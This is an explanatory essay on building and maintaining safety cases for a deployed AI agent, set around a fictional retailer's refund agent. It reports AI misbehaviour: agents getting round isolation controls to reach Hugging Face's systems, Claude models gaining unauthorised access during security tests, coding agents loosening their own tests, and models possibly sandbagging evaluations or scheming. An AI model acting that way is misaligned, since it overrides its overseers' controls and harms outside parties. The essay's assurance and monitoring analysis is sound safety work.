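| D10. People may share a story that gets past every layer. | G5.4, customers who adapt | Rebutting | Test with people who try to beat the layers. | Open |

The retailer's Baconian score is 6|10, or seven if the accepted doubt counts, but the three open defeaters matter much more than the score.

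D8 shows that G3.6 is false, because on that path the login is the only layer. G1 may still be true, since the login might work perfectly for six months. But the argument no longer supports G1, because the argument needs two layers on every path. The retailer could ask for the last four digits of the payment card before the agent discusses past purchases. Otherwise it has to tell the board that the single-failure claim does not cover the login.

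D9 could make the figures wrong. If the judge misses 40% of unowed refunds instead of 20%, and its misses overlap with the model's as much as the retailer assumed (φ = 0.43), the retailer pays about nine unowed refunds a month with every layer working, just inside its limit of ten. If the rules then fail, it pays about 15. The agent could therefore stay within the limit for months even though the single-failure claim was false.

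D10 could make G1 false even if every defence works as intended. The retailer already expects 5.6 unowed refunds a month. If somebody posts a story online that won them a refund, and five more people a month get refunds by using it, the total passes ten. The limit of one claim per account per day wouldn't help, because each person needs only one claim.

The retailer could accept D10 for a while, since it bears the loss itself and can cap the agent's monthly payouts. It would then have to raise the accepted level in the top-level claim, because the current level would no longer be supported. It has much less right to accept D8, because D8 affects its customers, whose purchases a stranger could read.

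### Finding defeaters

Many organisations leave the search for defeaters to a reviewer at the end. Hawkins thinks this is too late, because by then the system is built and its developers have spent months thinking only about why it is safe. In Hawkins's method, the developers challenge every element of each new level of the argument before they start the next. For the insulin pump, this uncovered a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard missing from the log. Developers should also concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the case.

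One practitioner in Diemert and colleagues' study worked for an organisation that had written a safety case for every release of its product. The first time it searched for doubts, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about 12 of them hard to fix. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* attributes results like this to confirmation bias, which helps engineers find faults when their task is to argue that the system is unsafe. Both accounts come from people who chose the method and liked it, and neither compares it with an ordinary review that took the same time.

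#### Language models as critics

Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested whether a language model could do some of the search for defeaters. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find. The claims came from two assurance cases for which people had already written defeaters. One case, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, covered a small drone's battery.

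The model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in each case and partly matched more than a third. It missed fewer than 15%, although it had no documents about either system. When the researchers asked for more defeaters for the battery, it produced five reasonable ones that they had overlooked. One was that the drone could use up its charge dodging interference, such as an attack by birds, which does happen to drones.

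The model had trouble producing defeaters that challenged unstated assumptions. For example, one claim about the collider concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model didn't produce this defeater. It also produced repetitive and far-fetched defeaters, including some about budgets, and the study didn't measure how long an analyst would take to sort through them.

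GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures are no guide to what current models would miss. Later work has moved from single claims towards whole arguments. Later in 2024, Viger and colleagues reported practical experience of using AI to support eliminative argumentation, and in 2025 Yu and colleagues studied language models as reviewers of GSN cases. The retailer can cheaply ask a current model to attack its argument. It should use a different model from those behind its agent and its judge, although Yang's measurements suggest that even models from different companies often miss the same things. The fraud specialist should list their own objections before reading the model's.

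### Recording them on Defeater Cards

The table's one-line entries will be hard to understand a year later, especially if the people who wrote them have left. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that some published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew from them 16 criteria for documenting a defeater well, and designed a standard card to meet those criteria.

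Each card has an identifier, a version, a date and a status, followed by six questions. A card for D9 might have these answers:

- *What?* The judge's result on made-up requests does not support G4.3.
- *Why?* If the judge misses 40% of unowed refunds, the retailer pays about 15 a month when the rules fail.
- *Who?* A fraud specialist raised it. Nobody who has studied the judge's model has reviewed it.
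- *When?* From the first day of use, and probably more often after Christmas.
- *Where?* Claims that goods arrived damaged, since no layer can inspect the goods.
- *How?* Ask a random sample of customers to return the item, and inspect it. Some dishonest customers will say they have thrown it away.

The table did not show that an auditor who reads only the refund records sees the same story that fooled the judge. The retailer therefore needs to check the actual kettles.

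One of Gohar and colleagues' examples resembles the retailer's worries about independence. A drone detects other aircraft with several sensors, and the safety argument relied on the assumption that combining them made detection more reliable. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors makes their shared errors worse. It also records that the proposed fix isn't available on every drone, and its status is still open.

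The researchers have published 12 more cards but have not yet tested whether the cards help other people. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author leaves out serious defeaters or fills the record with easy ones to make the case look strong. Cards don't protect against this, because the person who decides whether to write a card for a doubt is often the person who benefits from leaving it out.

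### Whether this is enough

Searching for defeaters answers part of Leveson's criticism because it changes what the author is trying to do. It does not remove confirmation bias, because the same people may raise the doubts and decide when they have answered them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write.

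The Nimrod is a hard test for the method because its safety case already listed the fatal risk as open, and people signed it off anyway. Adding a status column to that list would not have changed their decision. The retailer therefore needs a rule for what happens while a defeater is open. For instance, the rule could bar the agent from going live while any defeater that could make G1 false is open, unless a named director accepts that defeater in writing for a fixed period. The director should not be the head of customer service, and somebody outside the project should decide which defeaters count as answered.

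### When the search can stop

Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters. There is no list of possible defeaters to work through. Other safety engineering methods have an end point. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, engineers go through a system's parts and ask how each could fail, and guidelines help them decide when they have finished.

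The retailer's argument has about 40 elements. A small team could go through them in a day or two, checking whether each could be false, whether its support is relevant and whether the evidence is sound. This gives a minimum search that an outsider can check. The search wouldn't necessarily have found the former partner in hiding, who was missing from the argument, so the team also needs the hazard analysis and some people who deal with customers.

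A second check estimates how many defeaters are still missing, using a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Suppose the fraud specialist finds 12 serious defeaters and an engineer, working separately, finds 10, including 6 of the specialist's 12. If the engineer finds about half of all defeaters, as with the specialist's, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different defeaters, so about four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because obvious defeaters tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, for the same reason that separately written programs fail on the same hard cases. This makes a large overlap only a weak reason to stop searching, though a small one is still a good reason to continue.

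How long to keep looking for defeaters should depend on the harm. The retailer might stop looking for doubts about refunds once another is unlikely to change its decision, because it can afford to be wrong by a few hundred pounds a month. It should search longer for ways an address could be disclosed. At present, though, it needs answers to D8, D9 and D10 more than it needs an eleventh defeater.

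## What a deployer can take over from developers' safety cases

The retailer considered D6 (the worry that its provider might supply the wrong model) resolved because its software now checks the model version on every call. But the software reads the version from a field the developer fills in. Only the developer can show that this field is right, and if it is wrong, the check passes and the retailer never finds out.

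Every deployer's safety case needs some evidence that the deployer can't produce itself. A retailer, for example, can test how the model handles messages from its customers, but for much of the rest it has to rely on the developer's claims or do without them.

Engineers in older industries routinely take over safety claims from their suppliers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists documents that come with bought-in parts: a safety manual under the general standard for safety-related electronics, "assumptions of use" for car components, and "safety application conditions" for railway equipment. These documents state when the supplier's claim holds and what the buyer must do to keep it true. The paper found that developers of the most capable AI models do not currently offer customers safety cases of this kind.

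### Connecting two safety cases

GSN has an extension for arguments that span several documents. An author divides the argument into modules and marks some goals as public, which means other modules may rely on them. Another author can then draw an "away goal", which repeats the public goal and names the module that supports it.

An away goal can mislead because the contexts and assumptions in its home module still apply but don't appear in the borrower's diagram. Suppose a developer argues that its model rarely obeys instructions hidden in documents, assuming customers keep its content filter on. The retailer could copy the claim while running the model without the filter, and its diagram would still look sound.

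A GSN contract guards against this. It is a separate module that records which goal in one case supports which goal in the other, and contains the argument that the two cases' contexts and assumptions are compatible. It is not a legal contract, though the retailer would be wise to include the same terms in its purchase agreement. A GSN contract also makes it easier to change developers, because the retailer would have to repeat its tests and write a new GSN contract but could keep the structure of its own argument.

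### A contract for the version field

Suppose the retailer buys both its models from one developer, whose safety case includes a public goal, DG8, about the version field. The retailer adds a goal beneath G5, the branch about dependence between layers:

- G5.5 (goal): No action goes ahead on the output of a model version that the retailer has not tested.
  - *supported by* G5.5.1 (goal): The software blocks any action when the version field is not on the list of tested versions.
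    - *supported by* Sn7 (solution): Report of tests with wrong version names
  - *supported by* G5.5.2 (goal): The version field shows which model produced the output.
    - *supported by* K1 (contract): Contract with the developer's case, relying on DG8

The contract K1 compares the two cases term by term.

| Term | Developer's case | Retailer's case | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | DG8: The version field in every reply names the weights that produced it. | The field has to reveal any change that could affect the test results. | Partly. The developer can also change filters or hidden instructions, which the field does not cover. |
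| Route | Calls that go directly to the developer's service | The agent calls the developer directly, but the judge runs through a cloud reseller. | Not for the judge |
| Period | Until the developer withdraws the version on 31 May 2027 | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | Not for June |
| Customer's duties | Request a dated version and switch off automatic substitution. | The listed configuration includes both settings. | Yes |
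| Notice of changes | 30 days, for weights, filters and hidden instructions | Retesting takes two weeks. | Yes |
| Open doubts | No outside auditor has checked the field. | The retailer reruns 200 fraudulent test requests every week. | Partly |

An away goal would have hidden the mismatches in the route and the period. The retailer can fix the route mismatch by having the judge call the developer directly. To cover June, it needs a tested replacement; otherwise, G1 has to end a month early. The notice period deals with changes to filters and hidden instructions, as long as the retailer retests after every notice.

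The weekly rerun only partly makes up for the missing audit. The judge normally misses about 40 of the 200 requests. The retailer would notice if the developer quietly swapped in a much worse model that missed 80, but a rise to 44 could easily be chance.

K1 gives the retailer one narrow fact. A claim that the model itself is safe would be far more useful, and since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways for developers to argue for such a claim.

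### Which arguments travel with the model

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that a developer might make about an advanced model into four types. The developer can argue that the model is not capable of causing the harm (inability), that measures around the model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it (control), or that the model could cause harm but will behave well anyway (trustworthiness). The fourth type, deference, is for much more powerful systems and relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

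A deployer that buys access to a model gets the model's abilities and dispositions, so the developer's inability and trustworthiness arguments could in principle carry over. A control argument does not, because it relies on measures in the developer's own offices and computers. A deference argument would be useful only if the deployer had reason to trust the same advisers as the developer.

The early proposals were not meant for companies like the retailer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses what developers should have to explain, and its definition of a developer excludes "downstream developers who build products based on frontier AI systems". Much of this work also concentrates on catastrophes, whereas the retailer worries about single emails and £45 refunds.

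#### The inability template

Later in 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and their collaborators turned the inability argument into a template for safety cases about cyberattacks. Someone using the template lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses tasks that stand in for the real attacks, specifies how to test the model on them and reports the results. If the model does badly enough, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

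A developer's claim that its model cannot find and exploit software flaws would cover only attacks serious enough to matter to society. A model could fail every test for such attacks and still exploit an old, unrepaired flaw in the retailer's order database. The retailer therefore could not rely on the claim alone to show that the model cannot break through its permissions.

Feakins and colleagues found that one claim in the template, that the system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack", rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. A deployer especially needs that explanation, because it has to decide whether tests in another laboratory apply to its own system. The method is more useful to the retailer than any result. The retailer could list the ways its agent might exceed its permissions and try each one with the agent's real tools.

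#### The example case for safeguards against misuse

In 2025 Clymer and another group of colleagues published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse of an AI assistant. In the example, a fictional developer hires testers to try to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort they need. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers this effort would deter and how much risk remains. It keeps updating the estimate while the assistant is in use so that it can respond to new threats.

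The retailer could reuse little of a case like this. Safeguards against grave misuse are designed to detect dangerous requests, so they would miss a lie about a cracked kettle, which looks just like an honest complaint. The developer also could not ban a persistent fraudster, because all the retailer's customers reach the model through the retailer's single account.

Measuring effort would still help with G5.4, the undeveloped goal about customers who learn what the layers miss. If testers needed eight hours on average to invent a story that wins a £45 refund, few people would bother. But D10 is about people sharing stories, and the second person to use one needs only a few minutes. The retailer would therefore have to measure both how long a successful story takes to invent and how long it keeps working.

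#### Arguments that start before the tests

Feakins and colleagues think proposals of this kind have a more basic fault, because they present a model as safe on the grounds that the developer "cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". That would not be enough for an aircraft engine. Engineers test the engine, for example by firing birds into it, but the argument for its safety also covers the decisions they made from the first design onwards.

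Their own GSN case study covers two hazardous events. In one, a model has abilities that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, called deceptive alignment, a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

A safety case that includes controls from development would suit a deployer better, because it would document the part of the model's history that the deployer cannot test. It would still be weaker than its equivalent in aviation, because nobody can predict a language model's behaviour from the choices made in training nearly as well as an engineer can predict an engine's behaviour from its design.

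Feakins and colleagues might also be wary of K1. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of a model's life affect one another, and someone who examines each stage separately can miss these effects. The retailer cannot avoid the split, since two companies hold the evidence, but the criticism is a good reason to check the terms of a contract carefully and to test the whole agent afterwards.

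### Google DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind went beyond a template and published an inability case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

The argument has two steps. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both "stealth", the ability to hide what it is doing as well as the most skilled people can, and at least basic "situational awareness", an understanding of what it is, where it is running and who is monitoring it. Second, tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. If both steps are right, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, and the developer does not have to establish the model's goals.

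A deployer would find this very attractive because the claim seems to be about the model alone, so it should be as true at a retailer as at Google.

#### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument using Assurance 2.0, the method of building and challenging arguments described earlier. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

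The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and listed their concerns. They then examined its scope, drew up their own model of the system and the ways it could cause severe harm, looked for defeaters in every step, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three countercases.

Their first group of concerns was about what the claim covered:

- The case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own threshold, which was a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.
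- It did not make clear whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and filters.
- It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It did not explain what would bring its validity to an end, although developers deliberately improve many of the abilities that underlie stealth and situational awareness because they make products more useful.

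The second group concerned the step from scheming to the two abilities. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers found that this argument rested on an intuitive analogy between models and employees, without worked examples or data. They also found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code.

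Neither incident involved a schemer, but the claim still fails because people under ordinary oversight caused the damage. Knight Capital is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, since its loss was less than half their threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute the claim by itself, because it caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone.

The reviewers also thought the test results supported much less than the case claimed. They considered the results moderately good evidence that the model does not reliably show stealth at the level of top humans on the tasks tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same view of the results on situational awareness. For instance, the case did not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests.

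Two of the countercases matter for any deployer. One is that the safety case relies on human oversight without specifying it, although an AI system works faster than an employee and produces more than people can check. The other is that tests of a finished product cannot justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about how the organisation built and manages the product. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point.

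The review narrowed the claim considerably. The case covers only very large harms from misalignment, inside Google, under oversight that it does not describe, although the claim's wording suggests that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The case does not clearly cover mistakes, or a person misusing a model that is also scheming. Because it left known defeaters unresolved, the reviewers did not go on to assess how much confidence it deserved.

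Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. As research, it did well. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, and attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field. But a deployer is deciding whether to deploy, so it has to apply the stricter deployment standard.

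### A robot company inherits the case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* used RobotCorp, the invented company whose coding agent appeared earlier, to test how a deployer might inherit from a developer's safety case. RobotCorp makes robots that work next to people in factories and laboratories. It wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software, and hopes to rely on Google DeepMind's safety case covering the risk of scheming.

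If RobotCorp had written a contract like K1, Google DeepMind's claim would have failed almost every term. The claim is about use inside Google. The harm it rules out is about a hundred times too large for RobotCorp, which cannot accept a loss above $10 million or a death. The developer's side also has unresolved doubts. The worst mismatch is in oversight, because the claim depends on how Google monitors its models. The paper notes that "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment" and concludes that the supposed inability case is arguably a control case, the type that a deployer cannot take over.

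RobotCorp responded by limiting the agent to writing product code and by building its own controls, including automatic checks on every code change and physical limits on the robots that no software can override. It withdrew the inherited assumption that oversight works as well on an AI system as on people. It kept the inability argument as one of three branches supporting the case.

These changes affected the inherited defeaters, and others that the team had found for itself, in different ways.

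| Doubt | What happened to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may be a better programmer than the people who review its work. | Lost its force | The case no longer assumes that a person can outsmart the agent. |
| The agent may write more than people can read carefully. | Lost its force | Every change goes through the automatic checks. |
| The agent may act faster than anyone can respond. | Open | Checks before the code enters the product help, but the team still rates the doubt as serious. |
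| The model may recognise tests and behave differently. | Open for the inability branch only | The new controls examine the code, whatever the test results were. |
| Tools and memory may give the agent abilities that the tests missed. | Open | The tests did not cover RobotCorp's own set-up. |
| The tests of stealth and of situational awareness share one method. | Open | A fault in the method would undermine both. |
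| Nobody has defined "basic situational awareness" precisely. | Open | Without a definition, no result can settle the claim. |

The doubts in the first two rows no longer apply because RobotCorp dropped the claim they challenged, though nobody has answered them. The replacement claims are also open to doubt. For example, the automatic checks might all miss the same faults, and RobotCorp has yet to gather any of the evidence for the new claims. The change is still progress, because RobotCorp can measure whether its own checks miss the same faults but could never have measured whether Google's oversight works.

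The team expects to remove the inability branch from the next version. Many of the open doubts would defeat the case if it relied on inability alone, and they matter less only because the case now relies mainly on the controls. Keeping the branch also makes the case inconsistent, because it uses Google DeepMind's argument to build confidence but elsewhere describes that argument as flawed. Inability arguments will also probably stop working for the most capable models. The paper cites a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and the company Hugging Face, in which the agent displayed stealth and situational awareness.

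A trustworthiness argument would help deployers even as models became more capable, but the team knew of no safety case that made one. The team worked for 12 weeks on an invented company. Two of its members, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, had also worked on the external review, so the exercise does not independently confirm the review's findings. It does show how much a deployer has to build when the claim inherited from the developer does not fit.

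The retailer would get even less from Google DeepMind's case than RobotCorp did, because the retailer counts single disclosures and the case does not address anything that small.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a different use of safety cases. It argues that a developer should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects its early guidelines to change. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same day that it was pausing training of its latest models, after growing reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

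*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

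The retailer could adopt the dissent report almost unchanged. Its fraud specialist already looks for defeaters, but a list of them does not show how dangerous the agent is overall. A dissent report would give the board a second opinion on that, together with the project team's reply. The specialist would still be criticising colleagues, so the report would not replace an outside review.

The retailer can also adopt the veto, and might give one each to its finance director and its head of data protection. This is stricter than requiring one named director to accept each open defeater, because the most cautious reviewer decides. But senior people who read the same document will all miss whatever it leaves out, so they should read the dissent report as well. OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The retailer has good reason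 to copy this, because its head of customer service is probably judged on cost and speed.

The automatic pause needs more adaptation because pausing a refund agent, unlike pausing a training run, leaves customers waiting. The retailer could stop the agent's refunds and emails when an alert goes unanswered, but it would still have to deal with urgent messages about dangerous products.

Much of the rest, such as reviewing the training data and running experiments to find the cause of bad behaviour, applies only to whoever trains the model, but the results still matter to a deployer. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, including generating data and grading other models. If a faulty model had helped to grade both the retailer's agent and its judge, the two might share a weakness, and the retailer could not discover this for itself.

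The guidelines let OpenAI's internal oversight bodies see the safety case and auditors check it, but do not mention such access for customers. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and notify affected third parties as soon as possible. Whether a retailer counts as an affected third party may depend on its agreement.

### What to ask a developer for

A small retailer cannot force a large developer to answer questions. If the developer refuses, the retailer has to run its own tests or give the model's training no credit. This need not weaken its argument much. Under G4.1 the retailer has to show that the accepted levels hold even if the model's training fails, so it does not need to rely on the developer's claim that the model is well behaved. It does need some facts that it could never establish by testing, and these come first in the list.

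1. A correct version name on every reply, and notice before any change to the weights, the filters or the hidden instructions.
2. The date on which the developer will withdraw the version.
3. Prompt warning of any incident or discovery that undermines a safety claim, including whether the same fault could affect other models that the retailer uses.
4. The exact system behind each safety claim, so that the retailer knows whether the developer tested the bare model or one with tools, memory and filters.
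5. The conditions under which each claim holds, including any oversight that the developer took for granted and anything that the customer has to do.
6. The smallest harm that each claim rules out. A claim about billion-dollar losses does not help a company that worries about one leaked address.
7. The known ways in which the model fails, with measured rates. The retailer would particularly want to know how often the model obeys instructions hidden in an order's delivery notes or similar text.
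8. Test results for each case, along with the cases themselves, so that the retailer can run its own rules and judge on them and count the joint misses.
9. Any evidence that the model can distinguish a test from real use.
10. The doubts that remain open, with any dissent report or outside review. If a developer says there are none, the retailer should ask who looked.

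## Keeping the argument true after deployment

Suppose the board approves the safety case and release 1 starts work on 1 January 2027. The document will stay the same while much of what it describes changes. The developer will withdraw the model on 31 May. The customer service team wants the agent to change delivery addresses, which requires a new tool. A television advertisement brings in customers who, unlike those in the tests, write long, rambling messages and attach blurred photographs, and fraudsters learn which stories work.

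Any of these changes could make a claim false, or leave it true but without evidence. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that a well-supported claim may lose its support from one day to the next because of a new prompt, a changed setting or a newly discovered attack. Agents can also alter the evidence about themselves, as when a coding agent updates the tests along with the code. The refund agent has no code shell, but if the retailer's engineers use a coding agent to maintain the rule layer, that agent might loosen a rule and its test in the same edit.

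The new address tool could cause harm even if nobody changes a layer. The masking and the fixed-reply rule both act on any delivery address the buyer did not enter. Suppose the tool can reuse the last delivery address, and a buyer asks to send a second present to the same place as the first. The order system might record the former partner's new address as one the buyer had entered, and then neither layer would hide it.

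### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case ties its claims to measurements that continue after launch. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the idea to Denney, Pai and Habli. It also describes work on autonomous systems that contrasts the "world as imagined", on which engineers base the first version of a safety case, with the "world as observed" once the system is in use. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires such measurements and calls them safety performance indicators.

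For each important assumption, the retailer can choose an indicator, a limit and an action. It should choose the action in advance, because a manager who has to decide during the Christmas rush will be tempted to wait and see. Here are five entries:

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action comes from a model version that the retailer has tested. | Version field on each call; judge's misses in the weekly rerun of 200 fraudulent requests | One untested version, or 55 misses | Block the action. After 55 misses, hold all damage refunds until someone finds the cause. |
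| The agent affects the outside world only through the tools listed in C1. | Daily comparison of the live tools and permissions with the list | Any difference | Switch off the new tool until the team has repeated the hazard analysis. |
| Staff examine refunds before they approve them. | Share of requests that staff refuse each month | Below 5%, compared with 10% at launch | Give staff 20 requests with wrong summaries. If they approve more than four, require a second approver. |
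| Customers are not sharing a story that gets past the layers. | New accounts that describe the same damage in nearly the same words | Three in a week | Pay these claims only after the customer returns the item. |
| The masking hides every delivery address that the buyer did not enter. | Addresses that the masking should have hidden but a later layer catches | One | Stop the agent answering questions about deliveries. |

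The weekly rerun in the first entry backs up the version field and normally produces about 40 misses. If the limit were 50 and results varied as they would with fresh requests, a judge that had not changed would have about a 73% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in 26 weeks. A limit of 55 would reduce that to about 16%, while still giving the retailer about an 80% chance each week of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%.

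A falling rate of refusals could mean that staff have stopped reading the requests, as Anthropic's testers seemed to when they blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. It could also mean that the rules have improved, so fewer bad requests reach staff. Checking whether staff reject the wrong summaries distinguishes between these explanations, because attentive staff should reject them even if the rules have improved.

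The fifth entry is for failures that redundancy would otherwise hide. If the retailer counts what the later layers catch, it can treat a block by the fixed-reply rule as a warning that the masking has failed.

Counting disclosures would reveal very little, although it would be simpler. At the accepted level of 0.05 a month, the retailer expects 0.3 disclosures in six months, so it will probably see none. Even at five times that level, it would have a 22% chance of seeing none. The retailer might also never hear about the disclosures that happen, because the former partner may not know where the buyer got the address.

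### What a silent failure costs

Premise 5 of the single-failure argument is that somebody notices a failed layer and restores it in time. The retailer can calculate how often it must test its layers for this to be plausible.

Suppose a layer fails at a constant rate of λ times a day, nobody notices until the next test, and the tests are T days apart. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval, or T/2 days. The share of time for which the layer is down is therefore about

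λ × T/2.

If a layer fails once per 100 days and the retailer tests it every 10 days, the layer is down 5% of the time (0.01 × 10/2), or about nine days in the six months that the safety case covers. Daily tests reduce this to 0.5%, or less than one day.

The argument fails if a second layer breaks before the retailer notices that the first has broken. Release 1 now has six layers, including the login. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each layer fails independently once per 100 days. They also account for a layer being unable to fail again while it is down, which matters for long intervals.

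| Time between tests | Share of time that a given layer is down | Chance that another layer fails before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 days | 5% | 21% |
| 30 days | 14% | 48% |

With a test every 30 days, the retailer would have little better than an even chance of meeting G6, the goal of restoring a failed layer before another is likely to fail.

The number of unowed refunds depends mostly on whether the judge is working. The retailer expects to pay 5.6 unowed refunds a month while every layer works and 15 while the judge is down. If the judge is down 5% of the time, the average rises only to about 6.1. If nobody tests the judge, it will be down for an average of 54% of the six months, and the average will rise to 10.7 refunds a month, above the limit of ten.

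Testing more than once a day would not help much if repairs are slow. If the retailer tests daily and takes two days to repair a layer, the layer is out of action for an average of 2.5 days per failure, or 2.5% of the time, and most of that is repair. It is better to stop whatever the layer protects as soon as a test fails, so that slow repairs make customers wait but do not expose them to harm.

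Like the tests for joint misses, the daily test has to reach each layer separately. The retailer could send the judge ten requests it normally blocks and ten it normally allows, since a judge that blocks everything is also broken.

Assuming a constant failure rate is also a simplification, because layers often break when somebody changes something. The retailer should therefore run the tests after every change as well as every day. The table's last column is too optimistic if one bad update can break two layers at once.

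### Fault drills

A daily test can show that the judge is down, but not whether the other layers would cope without it or whether anyone would answer the alarm. For that the retailer needs a fault drill, in which it switches off each layer in turn in a safe copy of the system:

1. Engineers copy release 1, with invented customers, a payment tool that pays nobody and an email tool that delivers nothing.
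2. They switch off one layer without telling the staff on duty.
3. They send in a stored set of harmful requests and count how many get past the remaining layers.
4. They time how long the staff take to notice, stop the affected tasks and restore the layer.

The count is evidence for G4, the claim that the accepted levels hold when a layer fails. The times are evidence for G6. The engineers cannot switch off the model's training, so for that drill they replace the model with a program that proposes harmful actions, including refunds that no customer has requested.

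Drills can also test the paperwork. Dykstra suggests that auditors change a prompt, a tool's permissions or a setting, or remove some of the logs, and see whether the organisation can identify which claims have lost their support. The time this takes is the "invalidation latency". If an engineer adds the address tool to the copy on Monday and nobody questions the masking until Friday, the invalidation latency is four days.

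Before each drill, the retailer should check that the copy cannot reach the real payment system or send a real email. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

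Stored requests also become stale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use inside the company exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and replayed past cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. A replay is imperfect evidence because the model may not repeat what it did before. Still, the retailer can add every real failure to its drills. When it replaces the model in May, it can start by giving the new one 5% of conversations, about 250 a month, which is enough to expose common faults but not rare ones.

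The branch for premise 5 would then read:

- G6 (goal): The retailer notices a failed layer and restores it before another is likely to fail.
  - *supported by* St5 (strategy): Argument over detection and response
    - *supported by* G6.1 (goal): A daily test detects any layer that has stopped working completely.
      - *supported by* Sn8 (solution): Log of daily tests on each layer
    - *supported by* G6.2 (goal): Staff stop the affected tasks within 30 minutes of a failed test.
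      - *supported by* Sn9 (solution): Fault drill reports
    - *supported by* G6.3 (goal, undeveloped): The retailer detects a partly broken layer before it pushes any harm above its accepted level.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computers, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

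A dynamic safety case would have recorded the false assumption as "An agent in a closed test cannot reach the internet." An indicator that counts outside connections from closed tests could have shown that it was false. The limit would be zero, and any connection would trigger an instruction to stop all such tests. OpenAI's timeline dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, 46 days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

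People at OpenAI did see signs of trouble, but nothing obliged them to stop:

- In late May an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
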